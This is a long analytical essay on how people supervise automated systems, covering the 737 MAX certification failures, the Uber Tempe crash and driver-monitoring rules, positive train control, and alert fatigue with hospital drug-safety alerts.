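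Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots felt the force on the column and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. But the engineers did not simulate a faulty sensor or its other effects. On the accident flights, the stick shaker vibrated the captain's control column to warn of a stall, and alerts appeared because the speed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. The NTSB found that Boeing had not evaluated, in either the simulator tests or the safety assessment, how these combined alerts might affect whether pilots recognised the problem and which procedure they chose.

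In effect, Boeing had tested whether pilots could respond to a runaway stabiliser when little else competed for their attention. It was harder to recognise one among several apparent emergencies, each with its own checklist. The crew of the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, who had the same sensor fault and landed safely, worked through three checklists. MCAS activated several times before they used the cutout switches. The captain then turned the switches back on, found that the problem returned, and turned them off again. On all three flights, the pilots' responses differed from what Boeing had assumed.

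These problems were already known. In 1996, FAA researchers had reported that secondary alerts could make it hard for a crew to identify the primary failure. In 2002, a joint FAA and industry study found that manufacturers had no method for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design, and that the process for validating human responses needed improvement. A binding rule, section 25.1322, already required alerts to be intelligible even when several occurred at once. Under the main circular on safety assessments, trust in pilots also depended partly on a demonstration that the design would minimise their errors. The law required roughly the right thing, but the accepted way of complying did not make Boeing show that it had achieved it.

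### Training and maintenance

Many people in aviation have argued that this account is too easy on the crews and airlines. The previous Lion Air crew had survived the same failure. A procedure for a runaway stabiliser existed, and the Ethiopian pilots had been warned about this very fault. Indonesian investigators found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor before mechanics installed it. When the previous crew landed, the captain reported the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light, but the account of his report by the American safety board, the NTSB, does not mention the repeated nose-down trim. The NTSB also complained, in its comments on the Ethiopian investigators' final report, that they had said too little about the crew's performance.

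Most of these points are true, and better maintenance could have prevented the first crash, but they don't justify the safety assessment. Boeing's assumptions were supposed to hold for ordinary airline crews around the world, flying aircraft whose sensors sometimes fail. A safety assessment is meant to allow for problems such as faulty repairs and incomplete reports. Airlines also couldn't train pilots to recognise a false MCAS activation before the Lion Air crash, because Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manual.

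The survival of one crew is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows only that a crew could land the aircraft. The "major" classification required practically every crew to stop the failure promptly. The NTSB argued that training and experience will always vary, so designers should limit the consequences of a mistake. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that the 2019 report did not analyse the pilots' actions. An airline has good reason to retrain its pilots after such an accident, but a manufacturer can't use the need for better training to defend an assumption that pilots were already good enough.

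### What became binding after the crashes

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA but has no power to enforce them. If manufacturers assume that pilots will respond immediately to a failure, the board wanted them to consider all the alerts that could accompany it, and to change the design, procedures or training where pilots might respond differently. It also asked for validated methods of testing those assumptions, and for cockpit tools that would direct crews to the most urgent action.

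The FAA used stronger instruments for the 737 MAX itself. FAA (2021) traces its actions from the emergency directive after the Lion Air crash to the emergency order that grounded the aircraft after the Ethiopian crash. When the FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020, it issued an airworthiness directive, a binding order that an airline must carry out before flying the aircraft. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and does not activate if they disagree substantially. It activates only once for each high reading, and it cannot move the stabiliser too far for the pilots to hold the nose up with the control column. These technical safeguards work even if the crew hasn't identified the fault. Pilots also had to train in a simulator, but the FAA no longer relied mainly on the manual for protection, as it had two years earlier.

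Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act barred the FAA, after two years, from certifying an airliner without an alerting system that distinguishes warnings, cautions and advisories and helps the crew set priorities. The 737 MAX had kept an older style of alerting, and two versions were still uncertified when the deadline arrived. Congress exempted them, which weakened the general rule, but in return it required Boeing to add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence a false stick shaker, a distraction that all three crews had faced. Airlines had to retrofit both to aircraft already in service.

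The Act also led to binding rules on how manufacturers manage safety. As of August 2026, eCFR's *Safety Management Systems* cites section 102 of the law containing the Act as part of its legal authority. A safety management system is a company's formal process for identifying hazards, assessing risks and checking whether its controls work. Since 2024, the FAA has required companies that design and build airliners to have one, as it already required of airlines. The rule requires a manufacturer to look for bad assumptions, but doesn't specify how long a pilot may take to diagnose a failure or how many simultaneous alerts a test should include.

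Detailed methods for showing that a design is safe remain largely in advisory circulars. At the time of the crashes, the assessment process in the main circular was "not mandatory", although a manufacturer that skipped it had to demonstrate compliance another way, such as by flight tests. Nuclear applicants may likewise depart from their guide if they can justify the alternative. But that guide, NUREG-0711, directs reviewers to look for tests with crews in realistic scenarios, while the FAA's guidance supplied an assumption about pilots that Boeing could use with much less evidence. A company following permissive guidance has little reason to run a harder test voluntarily, especially if the result might force an expensive redesign.

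In August 2024, the FAA moved a principle from guidance into regulation. Section 25.1309 now requires that no single fault, such as one bad sensor, result in a catastrophic failure. This strengthens the rules for new designs, but it applies only to failures that the manufacturer has classified as catastrophic. Boeing classified false MCAS activation two categories lower because it expected pilots to stop it. A company that made the same assumption today could still conclude that one sensor was enough.

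## Driver monitoring and automatic train control: recommendations by accident investigators

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which issued recommendations after the 737 MAX crashes, also investigates road and railway accidents. It determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends ways to prevent another. It does not assign fault, and US law bars anyone from using its accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. It can't fine a company, order a recall or write a regulation. The Secretary of Transportation must answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days but may refuse them, and carmakers don't have to reply. The Board can do little more than grade the responses publicly, with labels such as "Open—Unacceptable Response".

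Two of the Board's longest campaigns concern operators who aren't paying attention. It asked for equipment that stops a train when the driver fails to, and Congress eventually made this compulsory. It has also asked for better ways of checking that drivers are supervising their partly automated cars, but its recommendations on this in the United States remain advisory.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's self-driving division had fitted with its own automated driving system. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and camera footage.

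The system drove by itself along a mapped route, with one operator in the driver's seat. She was supposed to watch the road and the system, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, note unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

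The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Uber had not programmed the system to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to expect this.

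The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for a full second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her when it began. When it ended, the hardest braking that Uber's design allowed could no longer prevent the collision, and the system was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. It instead sounded an alert and began to plan a gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

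The Volvo came with factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movements. The factory system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed ideal sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British test centre, re-enacted the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

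After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies so that the Volvo's automatic braking could stay on. It could have resolved this technical conflict earlier. Instead, like AECL with the Therac-25, it had given up an engineered safeguard and relied more on the operator.

Uber had also halved the number of operators in each car. Until the autumn of 2017, one operator watched the road while another logged events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, reasoning that a new tablet made logging simple enough, and this allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB accepted that the tablet was simpler, but pointed out that the sole operator now had to look away from the road to use it. A second operator would not guarantee that failures are caught, since pairs in Skitka's flight experiment missed as many of the automation's failures as people working alone. But a colleague in the next seat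 would probably discourage an operator from watching television for half an hour.

Cameras inside Uber's cars recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the video, and usually did so after a report of misconduct. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken Uber's ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Because the checks were so limited, Uber had reason to suspect that other operators had also broken the ban.

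The Board determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to begin a response that would have prevented the crash. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators, and lack of measures against automation complacency, as well as Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the state's committee on self-driving vehicles met only twice and that Arizona had collected no information from the companies to monitor the safety of their operations.

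The Board asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to require a safety self-assessment, which was voluntary, from anyone testing such a system on public roads. The Board also asked Arizona to require an application with a plan for managing inattentive operators.

### What steering sensors and cameras can detect

The Tempe operator was an employee in a test vehicle, but many ordinary drivers now supervise partial automation such as Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise. The car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches for hazards and takes over when necessary. Carmakers use two main methods to check that the driver is paying attention.

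The older method measures torque, the turning force on the steering wheel. A hand on the wheel usually pulls it slightly to one side, so the software issues a warning if the sensor registers no force for some time. But a driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone, or hang a weight on it, and an attentive driver with a very light grip may get a warning. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck in Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of that trip and had registered torque for a total of 25 seconds.

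The newer method uses a camera to track the driver's head and eyes and estimate where the driver is looking. This is much more direct evidence of attention, but the software still needs a rule for which patterns of looking count as distraction. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in early 2024 in which Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing three people. BlueCruise treated drivers as distracted only after they had looked away from the road for five continuous seconds.

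In the last five seconds before the first crash, in San Antonio, the driver looked at the car's central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each glance at the road reset the timer, so the system classed him as attentive although he had watched the road for only one second out of five.

In the second crash, in Philadelphia, the driver was probably holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put another person in the same position in the same model of car, the system classified looking at the phone as looking through the windscreen. The driver was also impaired by alcohol, which Ford's system was not designed to detect.

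Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars for safety, sets a stricter test for its top ratings. The car must alert the driver after three continuous seconds of looking away, and also when shorter glances add up to ten seconds within half a minute. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver had looked away for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, so a car that met this standard should have warned him about his repeated glances. He might not have responded, because BlueCruise had alerted him 29 and 8 seconds before the crash and he had gone back to the screen both times. Better detection improves the timing of warnings, but a driver can still respond to one with a brief look at the road and then look away again.

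Frequent warnings may also lose their effect. In a study that the NTSB cites, drivers whose cars required a hand on the wheel got a first-level hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. Either these drivers were often careless or the sensor often failed to detect their hands, and in both cases they would learn to treat the warning as routine.

### The Volvo test-track experiment

Even perfectly accurate monitoring of where drivers are looking might not be enough. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The drivers supervised a car with highly reliable automation for 30 minutes while following another vehicle. The vehicle in front then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag that the driver had to avoid.

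Reminders to supervise kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limitations and the driver's responsibilities. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers to whom the main result applies (28 percent) crashed while looking at the object they hit. *How do we know the driver is in the loop* (Ljung Aust, 2020), a presentation for Volvo Cars, compares how much these 21 drivers and the other 55 had trusted the automation. Only drivers with high trust crashed, and requiring hands on the wheel made no difference to how people responded.

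Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to drivers' expectations. The drivers saw the obstacle but apparently expected the car to deal with it, as it had dealt with everything else for half an hour. A gaze camera would have classed them as attentive. But a driver who waits a second or two to see whether the car will brake may have too little time left to act. This failure differs from Mackworth's vigilance decrement and the rare-target experiments, in which people failed to see or report a signal.

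The 28 percent figure may be too high for ordinary roads, because volunteers on a test track may assume that nobody would let them hit anything dangerous. On the other hand, the volunteers had only half an hour to build up trust, and owners use their cars for years. Drivers also do much better when the car alerts them to take over. In another test-track experiment, drivers got this alert before the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal roadworks, and none of them crashed.

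A car can prompt its driver to take over only if it detects a problem, and neither Ford braked before the BlueCruise crashes. In both cases, another vehicle had just swerved around the stationary vehicle, much as on Volvo's track. Ford had designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because it worried about false alarms and sudden braking in traffic. The owner's manual warned that the system was not for avoiding collisions but did not mention this limit, so drivers could hardly know that stopped vehicles on a fast road needed particular attention.

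### What became of the recommendations on Autopilot and BlueCruise

In 2017, after the Williston crash, the Board asked six carmakers to find a better way of sensing whether drivers were engaged and to prevent people from using partial automation in conditions it was not designed for. Five gave responses on driver engagement that the Board considered acceptable, but Tesla did not. In 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot crashed in Mountain View, California, while its driver was playing a game on his phone. The Board then asked NHTSA to develop performance standards for driver monitoring with SAE International, an engineering standards body, and to make them compulsory. SAE International never replied to the Board, and NHTSA continued to do research.

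NHTSA, unlike the Board, can make a manufacturer remedy a safety defect. It began investigating Autopilot in 2021, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. NHTSA had concluded that Autopilot's controls might not be sufficient to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but sent out a software update that made the alerts more prominent and suspended automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

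In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether this remedy was adequate. Some updated cars had crashed, and parts of the remedy required the owner to opt in or could be reversed by the driver. The crashes do not prove that the update failed, since nobody expected it to prevent all of them. But a driver who wants to watch a film is unlikely to opt in to stricter supervision. A recall also covers only one manufacturer's cars, after a problem has appeared, and does not set a standard for other manufacturers' new cars.

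The Board's advice may still have had some influence. Ford did not make partly automated cars in 2017 and never received that year's recommendations, but BlueCruise included two of the safeguards the Board had wanted. It used a camera to track the driver's gaze, and it allowed hands-free driving only on certain mapped highways. The Board praised both features but criticised Ford for letting drivers switch off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise, and for letting them set the cruise control up to 20 mph above the speed limit even with the speed-limiting function on.

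In March 2026, the Board replaced its request for standards with a more specific one, asking NHTSA to require driver monitoring that adds up short glances, distinguishes looking at the road from looking at a phone in the same direction, and repeats its alerts quickly. It also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on partial automation. The Board sent the recommendations to the Transportation Secretary on 14 April (NTSB, 2026). Ford told the reporter David Shepardson it would take them "under serious consideration", and NHTSA said it would review them and had three investigations of BlueCruise pending.

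The Board has had even less success with data recording. In 2017, it asked for rules requiring cars to record what their automation was doing before a crash. NHTSA planned to propose an amendment covering such data, but dropped the plan in 2025. Without Ford's help, investigators could not have told that BlueCruise was on in either crash. NHTSA relies on manufacturers to report accidents with partial automation, so gaps in the data make it harder for the agency to learn how well drivers supervise these systems.

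### Binding rules on driver monitoring outside the United States

Since 2024, the European Union has required new vehicle models to have a distraction warning system that follows the driver's gaze, and the requirement extends to all new vehicles from July 2026. It applies whether the driver or the car is steering. Manufacturers cannot sell a car without the system, but a driver can ignore its warning and keep going.

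UN Regulation No. 171, which came into force in September 2024, goes further for partly automated cars in the countries that apply it. The car must monitor the driver, escalate its warnings, and make a controlled stop if the driver still does not respond. A driver who is repeatedly inattentive cannot use the system for the rest of the trip. The regulation is legally binding and the car itself enforces it, but enforcement depends on how well the car can detect inattention. China's industry ministry published a draft compulsory standard in September 2025 that also covered monitoring of the driver's hands and gaze, with a proposed start in 2027.

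The United States does not apply the UN regulations. Manufacturers there certify their own cars to federal safety standards, and when the NTSB reported in March 2026, none of those standards set performance requirements for monitoring drivers who use partial automation. NHTSA has issued a binding standard for automatic emergency braking, and the NTSB considers that its test conditions cover stationary vehicles like those in San Antonio and Philadelphia. The order of precedence supports requiring automatic braking first, because it can act when the driver doesn't. But Ford's braking system did not recognise the danger in either crash, and the driver is still the safeguard against any hazard that newer systems also miss.

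### The moral crumple zone

In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber over the death in Tempe. Insurance Journal's *New NTSB Report in Fatal Crash in Arizona Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2019) reported in November that prosecutors had not yet decided whether to charge the operator. A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

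The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of outcome a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argued in a 2019 paper, quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, that a person in a complex automated system may similarly absorb the moral and legal responsibility when the system as a whole fails. This protects the system and the company behind it rather than the person. The person nearest to the accident is easy to identify and had, at least formally, the power to prevent it, while the decisions that made the accident more likely were often made by many people over several years.

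Much of the Tempe case fits this description. Uber's engineers chose the one-second pause and the limits on braking, and its managers removed the second operator and rarely checked the videos. The operator had no say in these decisions, yet she was the only person prosecuted.

There is also a good case for holding her responsible. She had three weeks of training and had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Company policy banned phones, and Arizona law bans drivers from watching video. An attentive operator would probably have avoided or softened the crash. She had started the programme before the drive and kept looking at the phone throughout, so this was not the brief lapse that affects almost everyone on a long watch. If operators faced no consequences for such conduct, pedestrians would have even less protection from test cars. The same reasoning applies to the Philadelphia driver,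 whom prosecutors charged with homicide while driving under the influence. According to Newsday, that case had no trial date as of March 2026.

The NTSB called the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". That seems too generous to her, because deciding to stream a show is different from gradually checking a reliable machine less often. Automation probably made streaming more tempting, since she could look away for 26 seconds at a stretch without anything happening, but that doesn't excuse her behaviour.

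The 21 drivers who crashed on Volvo's track are a much better example of people it would be unfair to blame. They were watching the road as instructed, and punishment could not have made them watch more closely. Threats can deter an operator from using a phone, but they do little to change expectations or keep attention from fading. Elish's concept is therefore most useful as an objection to blaming only the operator. A court can convict the operator who ignored the road and still ask whether the company, which had caught 18 others with their phones, should be held responsible for having her work alone.

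### How positive train control stops a train

Positive train control monitors the train's movements, so it works whether or not the driver is paying attention. Fitts and colleagues had praised railways in 1951 for this kind of automatic protection, but on many American lines safety still depended on the driver seeing and obeying signals.

A computer on the locomotive holds a map of the track, including its gradients and speed limits. It finds the train's position by satellite or from devices on the track, and receives signal settings, switch positions and temporary speed limits by radio. From these it identifies the next place where the train must stop or slow down and calculates how much distance the train needs. In simplified form:

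distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t the time the brakes take to work, and a the rate at which they slow the train. Suppose a passenger train is travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph), its brakes take 8 seconds to work, and they then slow it by 0.6 metres per second every second. It needs 240 + 750 = 990 metres to stop. At 495 metres from a red signal, the highest speed from which it can stop in time is about 20 metres per second (45 mph). Calculating this speed for every point before the signal gives the braking curve. On a 1 percent downhill slope, gravity reduces the braking rate from 0.6 to about 0.5, and the stopping distance from 67 mph rises to 1,140 metres.

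The computer compares the train's speed with the curve. If the speed gets close to the curve, the driver receives a warning and can brake normally. If the driver does not slow down enough, the system applies the brakes itself, even if the driver is asleep, texting or unconscious. The curve has to allow for uncertainty because a freight train's weight and brakes vary a lot. Too small a margin may let a train run past the signal, while too large a margin makes trains brake early, so the line can carry fewer of them.

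### From the first recommendation to a working system

Two commuter trains collided head-on at Darien, Connecticut, in August 1969, killing four people. After investigating the accident, the National Transportation Safety Board began recommending automatic train control, and it kept doing so over the next four decades. The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates railway safety, could have required automatic train control but judged that the safety benefits did not justify the cost.

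On 12 September 2008, a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth in Los Angeles and hit a freight train head-on. Twenty-five people died, including the commuter train's driver, who had been sending text messages. The Board named the distracted operator in its finding of probable cause, as it later did at Tempe. It also listed the lack of positive train control as a contributing factor. Congress passed the Rail Safety Improvement Act within weeks of the crash. The Act required railways to install positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried regular passenger trains or certain highly poisonous cargo. The system had to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by excessive speed, entry into work zones and movement through a wrongly set switch.

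Most railways missed the deadline. They had to develop equipment that would work on one another's tracks, obtain radio frequencies and survey thousands of miles of line. As the date approached, several warned that they would stop running passenger trains rather than break the law. In October 2015, Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowed railways that had made enough progress another two years. On 29 December 2020, twelve years after Chatsworth and more than fifty after Darien, the FRA announced that the system was operating on all 57,536 miles of route where the law required it.

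In May 2015, an Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia after taking a curve at more than twice the speed limit, killing eight passengers. In December 2017, another Amtrak train derailed on a curve in Washington state, killing three people. Positive train control would have slowed both trains, but it was not yet operating on either stretch of line.

The cost was also very high relative to the number of accidents involved. In 2010, the FRA estimated that installing and maintaining the system would cost between $9.5 billion and $13.2 billion over twenty years, depending on how it discounted future spending, and that the safety benefits would be worth less than $700 million. The Board has counted more than 300 deaths since 1969 in accidents that such a system could have prevented, or about six a year. A regulator comparing ways to save lives would probably have spent the money on something else.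 This is a serious argument against the statute, though not against the technology, and it helps explain why the FRA did not act until Congress required it to.

Automatic braking suits railways better than roads. A train cannot steer, a limited number of companies control the track, and the train's computer has data in advance on where it may have to stop. A car's computer has to detect a stopped vehicle from sensor data, often at night and at short range, and false alarms make engineers reluctant to let it brake hard. But positive train control generally does not protect against cars at level crossings, people walking on the track, or broken rails, and people at crossings or on the track account for most deaths on American railways.

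## Drug-safety alerts in hospitals: ignored warnings and blocked orders

Hospital prescribing systems mostly just warn the clinician who is ordering a drug, and clinicians dismiss most of the warnings. Positive train control can stop a train without the driver's agreement because a stationary train is usually safe, but blocking a prescription is riskier because going without a drug may also harm the patient.

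### From an order to an alert

When a clinician selects a drug on the computer, the software checks it against the patient's other drugs and recorded allergies, and sometimes against diagnoses and test results. It looks for matches in a table of known hazards, such as pairs of drugs that can cause bleeding when taken together. If it finds a match, a window describes the problem and may suggest an alternative. The clinician can accept the alert by cancelling or changing the order, or override it and continue.

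Clinicians can usually override an ordinary alert with a few clicks, and some systems ask them to pick a reason from a menu. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, describes a "nearly hard stop" in addition to full hard stops. It blocks the order unless the clinician justifies it by a deliberately inconvenient method.

### How often clinicians override alerts

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites an influential earlier review that reported override rates of 49 to 96 percent. Newer figures are mostly near the top of that range or above it. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* (2026) reports that staff overrode 98 percent of the 850,672 medication alerts they saw in 2023. Pharmacists saw the largest share of these alerts.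 Hospitals rely on pharmacists to catch doctors' prescribing errors, but they seem to face the same flood of warnings as the doctors.

Allergy alerts do no better. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, also from 2026, reports that clinicians overrode 98.9 percent of about 101,000 alerts, or 11 for each patient concerned. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that clinicians at another hospital overrode 92 percent of drug interaction alerts in 2023. It lists override rates of 58 to 95 percent from early studies and 91 to 96 percent from recent ones, so clinicians do not seem to have become more receptive to these alerts over two decades of electronic prescribing.

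### Justified and harmful overrides

An override can be the right decision. The doctor may know that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years, or may decide to give both and order extra blood tests. When clinicians overrode the allergy alerts, the reason they chose most often (43 percent of the time) was that they had noted the interaction and would take precautions. If that was true, the alert did some good even though it counts as ignored. But clinicians picked the reason from a menu, so it is only weak evidence that they thought about the alert.

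In the same data, clinicians overrode 98.5 percent of the alerts about life-threatening reactions, almost exactly the rate for milder ones. Perhaps most of the allergy records were wrong or irrelevant, even those that described a dangerous reaction. Many allergy records are of little use, since the most common reactions in the overridden alerts were itching, rash and nausea, which are often ordinary side effects. Or clinicians may have stopped distinguishing serious alerts from trivial ones.

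Settling this requires reviewing individual patients' records. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* did so for primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The researchers randomly chose eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode interaction alerts most often, and judged 68 percent of the 496 to be appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure, heart damage, and serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to too much serotonin.

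Even among the clinicians who overrode alerts most often, most overrides were reasonable, but nearly a third were not. That proportion may not hold for clinicians who override less. The review also covered only overrides, so it could not show how often clinicians obey an unimportant alert and withhold a drug that the patient needs.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Most alerts can be unimportant even when the rule behind them is fairly accurate, because dangerous orders are rare. Let p be the proportion of orders that are dangerous, s the proportion of dangerous orders that the rule flags, and f the proportion of harmless orders that it also flags. Then:

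share of alerts that matter = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose clinicians enter 10,000 orders, 1 percent of them dangerous, and an alert rule flags 90 percent of the dangerous orders and 10 percent of the harmless ones. It flags 90 of the 100 dangerous orders and 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 1,080 alerts, or about 8 percent, are for dangerous orders.

A clinician with perfect judgement would accept those 90 alerts and override the rest, for an override rate of 92 percent. A clinician who accepted 90 alerts at random would have the same override rate but catch only seven or eight dangerous orders. The override rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a clinician is excellent or isn't reading the alerts.

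By the same formula, flagging fewer harmless orders would raise the share of alerts that matter far more than catching every dangerous one. If the rule caught every dangerous order, that share would rise only from 8 to 9 percent. If it instead flagged 1 percent of harmless orders rather than 10, the share would rise to nearly half. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, the epidemiologist Brian Strom says that very few of the millions of possible drug interactions have proved clinically important. A hospital that loads a long list of them into its software is therefore choosing to flag a large share of harmless orders, which means a high f.

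### Overload and learned irrelevance

Clinicians might ignore alerts because they have too much to deal with, or because they have learned from experience that the alerts are useless. An overloaded clinician needs fewer alerts or simpler work, while one who has become used to a particular alert might respond again if it looked different.

Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations with three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. They covered about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. If overload was the cause, acceptance should have been lower among clinicians with more work, sicker patients or more uninformative alerts. If clinicians became desensitised, they should have accepted a new alert often at first and then less often over time.

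Clinicians who saw more patients accepted alerts about as often as the others. But the likelihood of accepting a reminder was 30 percent lower for each additional reminder per visit. A clinician who accepted 20 percent of reminders at three per visit would be expected to accept about 14 percent at four. About a quarter of reminders were repeats for the same patient in the same year, and acceptance was 10 percent lower for each five-percentage-point increase in that share.

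The pattern for drug alerts was similar but much less certain. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of them, so acceptance could not fall much further, and the effect of repeats was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for other factors.

Ancker and colleagues found no desensitisation to the six newly launched reminders they could follow over time. They cite an earlier study that did find it, in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

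Ancker and colleagues treat the effect of repeated alerts as support for overload, since dismissing an uninformative alert takes effort. The effect fits learned irrelevance at least as well. A clinician who sees the same warning about the same patient for the third time can easily learn that it can be ignored, and if effort alone were the problem, a heavier workload should also have mattered. Ignoring reminders could also produce repeats, since a clinician who ignores one is likely to see it again at the patient's next visit.

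Interviews give some support to learned irrelevance. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), one clinician said the alerts at their hospital were so ineffective that staff didn't rely on them, "so there's no fatigue involved". Another described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and dismissing an alert that was relevant but badly timed. Cutting repeated and irrelevant alerts would help under either explanation, so it is more likely to work than changing the alerts' appearance.

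### Fewer and better alerts

Some alerts are broken. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes one that asks hospital staff to verify a new patient's home medications but also fires when a doctor at an outpatient clinic opens the record. Another appears when physicians start the verification before the pharmacists have finished their part. Staff are right to override such alerts, but the hospital can fix them only if somebody reviews the overrides.

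Clinicians do accept alerts that are specific enough. The Harvard-affiliated practices had removed unimportant interaction alerts, and clinicians there accepted 40 percent of the rest. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers an alert for patients whose genes make them slow to break down common painkillers such as ibuprofen. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63 percent. The rate stayed between 60 and 66 percent in each of five years, so clinicians did not come to ignore the alert over time.

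The overrides in that study also look selective. Clinicians accepted only 40 percent of the alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, but about 96 percent when the patient had not, judging from the remaining figures. They seem to have read the alerts and weighed them against what they knew, although a painkiller the patient has taken before isn't necessarily safe to take again.

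These comparisons are observational, and the hospitals differ in their patients, clinicians and alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a before-and-after study in which override rates fell when a hospital discontinued irrelevant alerts. But removing alerts that clinicians always dismiss lowers the override rate even if they pay no more attention to the rest. A better test would be whether clinicians then catch more of the dangerous orders. Removing a rule also means losing its occasional correct warnings.

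### A trial that blocked the order

If clinicians ignore warnings, a hospital could make the most important ones harder to dismiss. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a randomised trial of this idea that they and their colleagues began at two Philadelphia hospitals in August 2006. The trial concerned the interaction between warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Strom considered this one of the very few interactions that research had shown to matter, which made it a good candidate for a stronger alert.

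The researchers assigned 1,971 clinicians, nearly all of them resident physicians, either to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned them about the risk, or to a nearly hard stop, a new on-screen alert. The alert said that prescribing the two drugs together was "completely prohibited" unless the antibiotic was urgently needed. To go ahead, a clinician had to phone the pharmacy or enter that the antibiotic was for preventing a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians used the pneumonia exception for only seven alerts.

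After 57 percent of the 194 alerts, the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the control group, the same was true of 13.5 percent of the 148 orders that would have set off the alert. The effect was large, but the ten-minute limit favoured a pop-up over a phone call, which might well come later. The trial also did not compare the hard stop with an ordinary alert. The response was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, so even a blocked order may become somewhat less effective over time.

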